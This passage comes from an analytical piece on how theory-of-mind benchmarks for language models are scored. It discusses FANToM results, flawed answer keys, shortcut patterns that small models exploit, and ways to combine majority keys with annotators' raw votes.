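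This is evidence against pure memorisation, but also against the idea that answering correctly requires mechanisms used only for reasoning about other minds. Human brains seem to differ, since one region responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs. The belief and photograph prompts used only three story templates, and the model may have belief-specific computations that the experiment missed. The method also needs questions with a definite answer, because it measures how far the model moves away from that answer.

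### What keyed tests still reveal

The 2023 benchmark FANToM uses conversations in which someone leaves, misses some information, and may come back. The test-taker has to say what a participant believes and list who could answer a question and who has a piece of information. On the strictest score, which gives credit for a set of related questions only if every answer is right, graduate students got 87.5% and GPT-4 got 12.3%.

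A re-run in 2026 used 174 of the 870 sets. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The models did better on questions about one person's belief than on questions that required a full list of who knew something, while people had done about equally well on both. This gap suggests that the models don't keep one consistent record of who knows what. The gap would be hard to detect without linked questions that have definite answers.

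The gap between 67.4% and 87.5% is approximate, because the re-run used a language model to grade answers and took the students' score from the original study. Some of the answer keys are also doubtful. In one conversation, Collin explains a family tradition while Elena is present. Elena leaves, and when Nina arrives, Collin greets her as Elena. According to the key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know the tradition. A model answered that he believes she does, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, and was marked wrong.

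Scores for single questions are higher. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report 90% for GPT-5.4 and 95% for a much smaller model that they trained partly on other FANToM conversations. These figures are compatible with the lower scores under stricter scoring, because a model with an independent 90% chance on each of four questions will get all four right only 66% of the time. Neither study tested GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5, so we can't tell from them whether the newest models still trail people on FANToM.

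Chung and colleagues counted only exact matches on their nine benchmarks, even for models that give probabilities. Jev averaged 73.2%, GPT-3.5 71.6% and GPT-5.6-Luna 70.9%. Without the benchmarks' control questions, GPT-3.5 scored higher than Jev, 70.9% to 69.1%. Surprisingly, a model from 2023 did as well as one from 2026. Either the newer model is no better at these questions, or something about the answer keys and the format limits the scores.

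The keys also made it possible to check Jev's probabilities. Jev was at least 90% confident in about 47% of its answers on both ToMATO and SimpleToM, a set of stories about everyday situations. Of those answers, 1.8% were wrong on ToMATO and 34.9% on SimpleToM. A developer who relied on Jev's confidence would need to know which kind of question it was answering. But some SimpleToM questions call for a judgment about a character's behaviour, so a few of the "errors" may be defensible, and only human votes could show how many.

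### Patterns that human checkers miss

A test with a correct answer key can still be flawed, because something other than the story's meaning may reveal the answers. *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation* (Soubki and Rambow, 2025) surveyed 16 studies that measured theory of mind in language models. Nearly all checked for problems that people can spot, but fewer than half looked for patterns that only a machine might exploit. None of the studies in which a model outperformed people looked for such patterns.

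Soubki and Rambow then trained three very small, old language models on four of the datasets and tested them on questions held back from training. Average accuracy was 49% to 66% on FANToM and Common-ToM, which is based on real conversations. It was 93% to 97% on BigToM and 97% to 100% on SimpleToM. Models this small are unlikely to have learned general social reasoning from a few thousand examples, so the answers in BigToM and SimpleToM must be unusually predictable.

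That doesn't prove larger models exploit the same patterns without training. On Chung and colleagues' selection of SimpleToM questions, which have two options each, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 49.7%, no better than guessing. Some of the patterns may also be legitimate. On BigToM, for example, a small model may have learned the phrases that state whether a character noticed the change.

Another result shows how such a pattern can be mistaken for reasoning. Chung and colleagues asked Jev whether a SimpleToM character was aware of something, then included Jev's answer when asking what the character would do. Its accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 80.5% when it was shown the first question without an answer. Always supplying "no" produced exactly the same choices, so the improvement didn't depend on working out what each character knew.

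Human checkers miss these patterns because they read each story to confirm that its answer is right, which gives them no reason to notice that one phrase predicts the answer across thousands of questions.

Soft labels wouldn't solve the problem, because a pattern that predicts the answer key can also predict how people vote. Suppose the correct answer to every story containing the word "unnoticed" is the object's old location, and 95% of people choose it. A model that reacts only to that word can learn to output 0.95 for the old location and 0.05 for the other answer, and its distance from the distribution of people's answers will be zero. The same can happen with contested questions, because a model could learn how people usually split over any curt remark.

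The remedy is to write questions on which the shortcut fails. In *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities*, Ai2, which helped create FANToM, explains that the wrong answers to some belief questions deliberately share more words with the conversation than the correct ones do, so a model that copies the most similar text will score badly. Soubki and Rambow recommend that builders always train a small model on a finished benchmark to check for such shortcuts.

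Questions can also be easier than they look. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watched the cake's last move together, the fourth-order question about them has the same answer as "Where is the cake?" You and colleagues counted how many separate events a reader needs to settle each layer of belief, and found that only 2.5% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions needed a different event for every layer. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 beat adults at the sixth order, but You and colleagues had similar doubts about its test. Even answer keys produced by a program need checking. You and colleagues also found that Hi-ToM contains two copies of each of its 600 questions, and that the copies have different gold answers in 138 cases.

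### Compromises between a key and a distribution

Several designs keep some of the convenience of an answer key while allowing for disagreement. The table applies them to "Fine, do what you want", on which ten annotators split 6/3/1, and adds "delighted" as an option that nobody chose. In the third row, we assume that annotators also listed every answer they found reasonable, and that at least half accepted "annoyed" and "hurt".

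| What counts | Annoyed | Hurt | Indifferent | Delighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority key | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority key, reported by level of agreement | 1, as a contested item | 0, as a contested item | 0, as a contested item | 0, as a contested item |
| Any answer that half the annotators accept | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Cannot tell" as the key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw votes (total variation distance, lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 |

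Reporting results by level of agreement needs no new scoring method, and it lets people reading the results discount errors on contested items. But "hurt" still gets the same mark as "delighted". As with filtering by agreement, chance affects the grouping. If 60% of all readers would say "annoyed", then seven or more in a sample of ten will say it 38% of the time, and the message could be grouped with the clearer items.

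Accepting every answer that enough annotators consider reasonable gives "hurt" fair credit but ignores that "annoyed" is more popular, so a model that always said "hurt" would get full marks. When two of four options count as correct, random guessing also succeeds 50% of the time instead of 25%. The builder also has to choose a threshold and pay for response sets.

"Cannot tell" suits questions where the story leaves out a necessary fact. For this message, it would not distinguish a reader torn between "annoyed" and "hurt" from one with no idea. If "cannot tell" were marked as the correct answer, "annoyed" would score 0 even though it is the best guess. The option must also be correct on some questions and wrong on others. In HopToM's multiple-choice version, "I don't know" was never correct, so including it could only penalise cautious answers.

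Another approach is to choose the score by type of task. *OdysSim* (2026), which covers models that simulate people, uses accuracy for theory-of-mind tasks and correlation with human ratings for a survey task. Accuracy works for the question about Noor's oat milk. But the question about the text message would also be scored by accuracy, since it counts as theory of mind, and the three votes for "hurt" would not count toward the score.

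Keeping both a key and the raw votes loses the least information. The main drawbacks are the cost of annotators and the possibility that the two scores will rank models differently. The key adds little if it is only the majority vote, which anyone can calculate from the votes, but it is more useful when it comes from another source. If the friend later said she had been hurt, the key would be "hurt" and the votes would still be 6/3/1. A model that gave 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would match the votes exactly but give "hurt" a probability of only 0.3.
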